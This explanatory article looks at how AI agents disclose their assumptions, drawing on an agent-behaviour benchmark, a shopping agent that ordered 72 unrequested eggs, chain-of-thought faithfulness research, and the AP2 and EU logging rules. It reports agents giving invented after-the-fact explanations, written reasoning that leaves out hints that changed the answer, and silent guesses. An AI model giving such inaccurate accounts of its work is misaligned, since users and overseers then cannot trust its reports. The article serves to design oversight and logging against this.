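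Developers can sometimes make an action more reversible. For example, an email program can hold each message for a minute so that the user can object to the agent's choice of recipient. This only helps if the user is looking at the screen during that minute.

On long jobs, early disclosure can be worthwhile even if the agent hasn't committed to anything. Suppose an agent assumes at step 2 of 30 that a report should be in pounds, with a 20% chance of being wrong, and each later step costs $1 to redo. If the user learns of the assumption only at the end, a mistake costs $28, so the expected loss is $5.60. A short note at step 2 could avoid most of that loss, and the agent can keep working while the user reads it.

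### How often agents flag an assumption

Developers have to build most of this themselves, because models disclose their assumptions unevenly. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models go about everyday tasks such as planning travel or managing personal finances. Each model attempted 86 tasks three times, for a total of 4,644 runs. The models could search the web, run code and question a simulated user, who had private information about the situation and revealed some of it when asked.

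One of the 23 behaviours in the comparison is how an agent handles missing information. It has five categories, illustrated here with invented examples of advice about a hotel:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks which Cambridge, and recommends nothing until the user answers |
| Proceeds and asks | Recommends hotels in England while asking which Cambridge |
| Proceeds with flagged assumptions | Recommends hotels in England and states that it assumed England |
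| Proceeds with unflagged assumptions | Recommends hotels in England as if the user had named it |
| Omits dependent content | Gives general booking tips and no hotels, without explaining why |

The judge labels a run by the agent's first response to the first missing fact that could change the result. An agent that asks about the city and then silently guesses the budget would therefore count as asking. The category of flagged assumptions is also broad enough to include agents that only point out some uncertainty. A disclosed default goes further, because it also tells the user how to change the value.

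The judge was a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which did not know which model had produced each run and labelled every run three times. Song and colleagues chose it from four candidates by comparing their labels with those of three people on 17 runs. Its labels matched the human majority in 83.5% of the cases where there was one. The people themselves agreed unanimously on only 47.3% of labels, so some of these categories are hard to apply. (Both figures cover all 23 behaviours.)

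When information was missing, 14 of the models flagged an assumption in 35.5% of runs on average. The other 64.5% includes runs in which the agent asked a question, so the rate of silent assumption was lower than that. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, but some of the smaller ones did not. Qwen and Google's models often filled in the missing information without asking or mentioning it. Across all 23 behaviours, two Claude models were less alike than the average pair of models in the comparison, so a developer can't rely on the brand to predict how a model will behave.

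The agents were only asked for advice, so they did not commit the user to anything. But a user can act on advice that rests on an unstated assumption. In Song and colleagues' example, someone who relies on public transport books accommodation based on a travel plan, then discovers that the agent assumed they had a car.

A developer could try to change this with an instruction. Song and colleagues added instructions to the prompts of two Gemma models to push each towards its rarest behaviour. In the larger model, a request for decorative symbols raised their use from 16.5% to 98.4% of labels. For missing information, the rarest behaviour was silently leaving out the affected part. The instruction raised this from 1.6% to only 11.6% in the larger model and had no effect on the smaller one. This suggests that the handling of missing information is harder to change than formatting. Getting a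 model to flag its assumptions may be easier, but the test did not include an instruction to do so.

### Seventy-two eggs

In November 2026, Matt Smith of Rebellionaire, an equity firm, posted a screenshot of a chat with his shopping agent. The agent had put four 18-egg cartons in his cart, and all 72 eggs were delivered to his house. When he asked why, the agent replied, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the egg entry in a photo of his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that eggs weren't on the list, the agent agreed that it had added them for no reason. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) relies on Smith's screenshot, so it doesn't establish what the agent actually did.

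Neither explanation is good evidence of what happened. The agent could have misread another line as eggs, copied an earlier order, or accepted the shop's suggestion. It said "without any reason" only after Smith had rejected its first explanation, and that answer fits whatever he might have said next.

The agent also referred to "the cart you checked out", which suggests that Smith paid for the eggs himself. If so, he could probably have seen them on the screen, but they would have been easy to miss among the things he had asked for. Software could have compared the cart with his list and put "Not on your list: 4 cartons of eggs" at the top. It would need only a record of where each item came from, not an explanation from the model. An item with no recorded source would be reason enough to stop before checkout.

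### Reasons made up afterwards

A sceptic could argue that recording an agent's reasons is pointless because the model may invent them. The eggs example supports this, at least for reasons given after the event. Research from 2025 shows that reasons the model writes down as it works can be misleading too.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning left out a hint that had evidently changed the answer.

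In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models questions such as whether one thing is bigger than another, then reversed the question. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened at a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The method catches only contradictions, so a model could pass without stating its real reasons. Still, the very low rates suggest that stated reasoning isn't always as unreliable as in the hint experiments, though all of these models are now old.

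Models also describe their own habits poorly. Song and colleagues asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about how they typically behave, repeating each question ten times. When asked how they handle missing information, the models chose flagging assumptions 62.1% of the time, but they did this in 35.5% of runs. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a model that flags assumptions in 40% of its runs, and does everything else less often, could accurately pick that answer every time. It is fairer to compare each model's most frequent answer with its most frequent behaviour. These matched for 50.9% of the 23 behaviours, compared with 33.3% for random answers. But each model's answers matched the behaviour of the other 13 models almost as often, at 48.7%, so they contain little that is specific to that model.

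The record of what an agent assumed shouldn't depend on the model's explanation. Instead, the software can log each value when the agent sets it, along with what the agent had read by then. If the model gives "from the calendar" as its source for some dates, the software can check whether the agent had opened the calendar and whether those dates were in it. The record should label any reason the model gives as the model's own claim. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit old entries, because it could change them to fit a later explanation.

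When the source of a value is disputed, a developer can test it with the method used in the hint experiments. Suppose the developer reruns Smith's job ten times with his order history and ten times without it, and four cartons of eggs appear in eight of the runs with the history and none of the runs without it. The order history is then the likely cause, whatever the agent writes about it. Reruns are too expensive to do for every purchase, and the developer must have kept the original inputs and the same version of the model.

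### Lists that nobody reads

The other objection is that people ignore long disclosures. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a social network that didn't exist. Three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but participants spent less than a minute on average. About 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

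More people would probably read a list of eight booking values than a legal document, because the list is much shorter and describes a room they are about to sleep in. But participants in Shome and colleagues' study had trouble finding the important points in agents' logs, which suggests that a complete list is a poor way to tell users anything urgent.

The agent should therefore rank its assumptions and show only the top few. It can score them much as it scores a question, by multiplying the chance of a mistake by the loss the user could still avoid. With invented numbers for the hotel:

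| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Loss the user can still avoid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guest | 10% | £150 | £15.00 |
| Refundable rate | 20% | £60 | £12.00 |
| Nights | 5% | £140 | £7.00 |
| Double bed | 10% | £5 | £0.50 |
| No marketing emails | 2% | £1 | £0.02 |

The first two go into the notice's second line, and the nights are already in the first. The order can change over time. For example, once the cheaper rate sells out, the user can no longer save £60 by switching, so the rate drops off the list.

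The model usually estimates these chances. It generated no alternative to one guest, so it might put the chance of a mistake there at zero. A fixed rule can correct for this by moving a value to the top if it affects money or other people and the agent either took it from a preset or has no source for it.

A short notice may not work either. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simpler privacy notices and warning labels, and found that they hardly changed what people understood or how much they were willing to disclose. An agent's notice has the advantage that the user can act on it immediately by pressing "Change". To measure whether that matters, a developer could plant harmless mistakes, as with approval requests, and compare how many users correct them when shown the two-line notice and when shown the full list.

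### Assumptions in a software specification

Programmers already have a tool that lists a coding agent's assumptions before the agent does most of the work. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), a request like "add photo sharing to my app" leaves "potentially thousands" of requirements unstated. The agent will guess some of them wrong, and the programmer often finds out only well into the implementation.

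GitHub's Spec Kit toolkit divides a coding agent's work into four stages: a specification, a plan, a list of tasks, and the code. At each stage, the agent writes a text file that the programmer can read and correct before the next stage.

While writing the specification, the agent makes informed guesses about open points where it can and lists them in a section headed "Assumptions". If a choice has a large effect, has several reasonable readings or lacks a reasonable default, the agent inserts the marker "NEEDS CLARIFICATION" with a specific question. For a photo-sharing feature, it might assume a common image format and use the marker to ask who may see the photos.

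The agent may use at most three markers for open questions, a limit also given in the documentation on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals. If it has more than three questions, those about scope come first, followed by security and privacy, user experience, and technical details. The limit keeps the agent from asking about everything, but it applies regardless of how much is at stake. If there are three open questions about scope, the agent has to move even a serious privacy question to the list of assumptions, where the programmer may skim over it.

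A later command partly makes up for this. According to SkillsMP's *speckit-clarify*, a copy that names GitHub's template as its source, the command looks for underspecified parts of the specification and asks up to five more questions. Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, publishes a version in which the agent adds each question and its final answer to the file under the day's date, then updates the requirement that the answer affects.

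In Tessl's version, the agent can recommend an answer, and the programmer can accept it by replying "yes". The file then records the answer just as if the programmer had chosen it unprompted. Defaults can strongly influence people, so the record should also show that the agent recommended the answer.

These files contain the values, the questions and a date, but unlike the hotel record, they have no set place for rejected alternatives or sources. That may matter less for software, because the programmer can still easily change a specification, whereas a hotel agent may already have paid by the time it has something to report.

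### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases by agents. Its records carry digital signatures, which make them harder to alter than a text file. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two documents: a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

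If the user is present, the process goes like this:

1. The hotel signs a file describing the final booking and its price.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates. Each contains a hash of the hotel's file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Any change to the price would produce a different hash.
3. A "trusted surface" displays the purchase, and the user signs. This screen has to run on ordinary code, with no language model involved, so the agent can't misdescribe what it is buying.
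4. The hotel and the payment companies check their mandates and return signed receipts.

If the user won't be present, they sign a set of limits in advance, such as a refundable room in Cambridge, England, for up to £540. The agent later signs the final purchase with its own digital key, and the hotel's software must check the purchase against every limit that applies. AP2 recommends that this permission expire as soon as the agent has had a reasonable time to finish the task. To prevent the agent from using one permission for several purchases, AP2 also forbids it to submit a second purchase until it receives a rejection of the first. AP2's earlier documentation called the advance limits an Intent Mandate and the approval of a specific purchase a Cart Mandate, and some articles still use those names.

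In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together provide evidence of what the user and each company saw. AP2 is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose documentation also describes stored mandates as evidence of the user's consent.

But AP2 doesn't record how the agent worked out what the user wanted. The final mandate for the hotel would list one guest whether the user had said so or the form had supplied it. If the number is wrong, the signature would help the hotel prove that the user accepted the booking, and nothing in the mandate would show that the agent had guessed. A developer can fill this gap by storing the purchase's hash in the assumption record, which ties each guess to the booking it went into. The developer also has to decide how long to keep both records, because AP2 sets no period.

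### The logging duty in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee how it operates. Providers and organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a regulation that came into force in July postponed it. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new dates cover the first three sections of the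 Act's Chapter III, which include Article 12.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made the change, didn't amend the text of Article 12. But it lets the European Commission limit the duty for AI in certain regulated products if the rules for those products already provide equivalent protection.

Few of the agents discussed here would have to comply. Annex III covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not booking hotels or buying groceries. A recruitment agent would probably have to comply. If a manager wrote only "experienced" and the agent assumed a minimum of five years' experience, that assumption could determine who gets an interview.

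Even there, Article 12 doesn't explicitly require a list of assumptions. A provider could log that the agent rejected an applicant at 10:14 and leave out where the five-year figure came from. That log would do little to help anyone investigating why experienced applicants were turned away, so a provider has good reason to record the source too.
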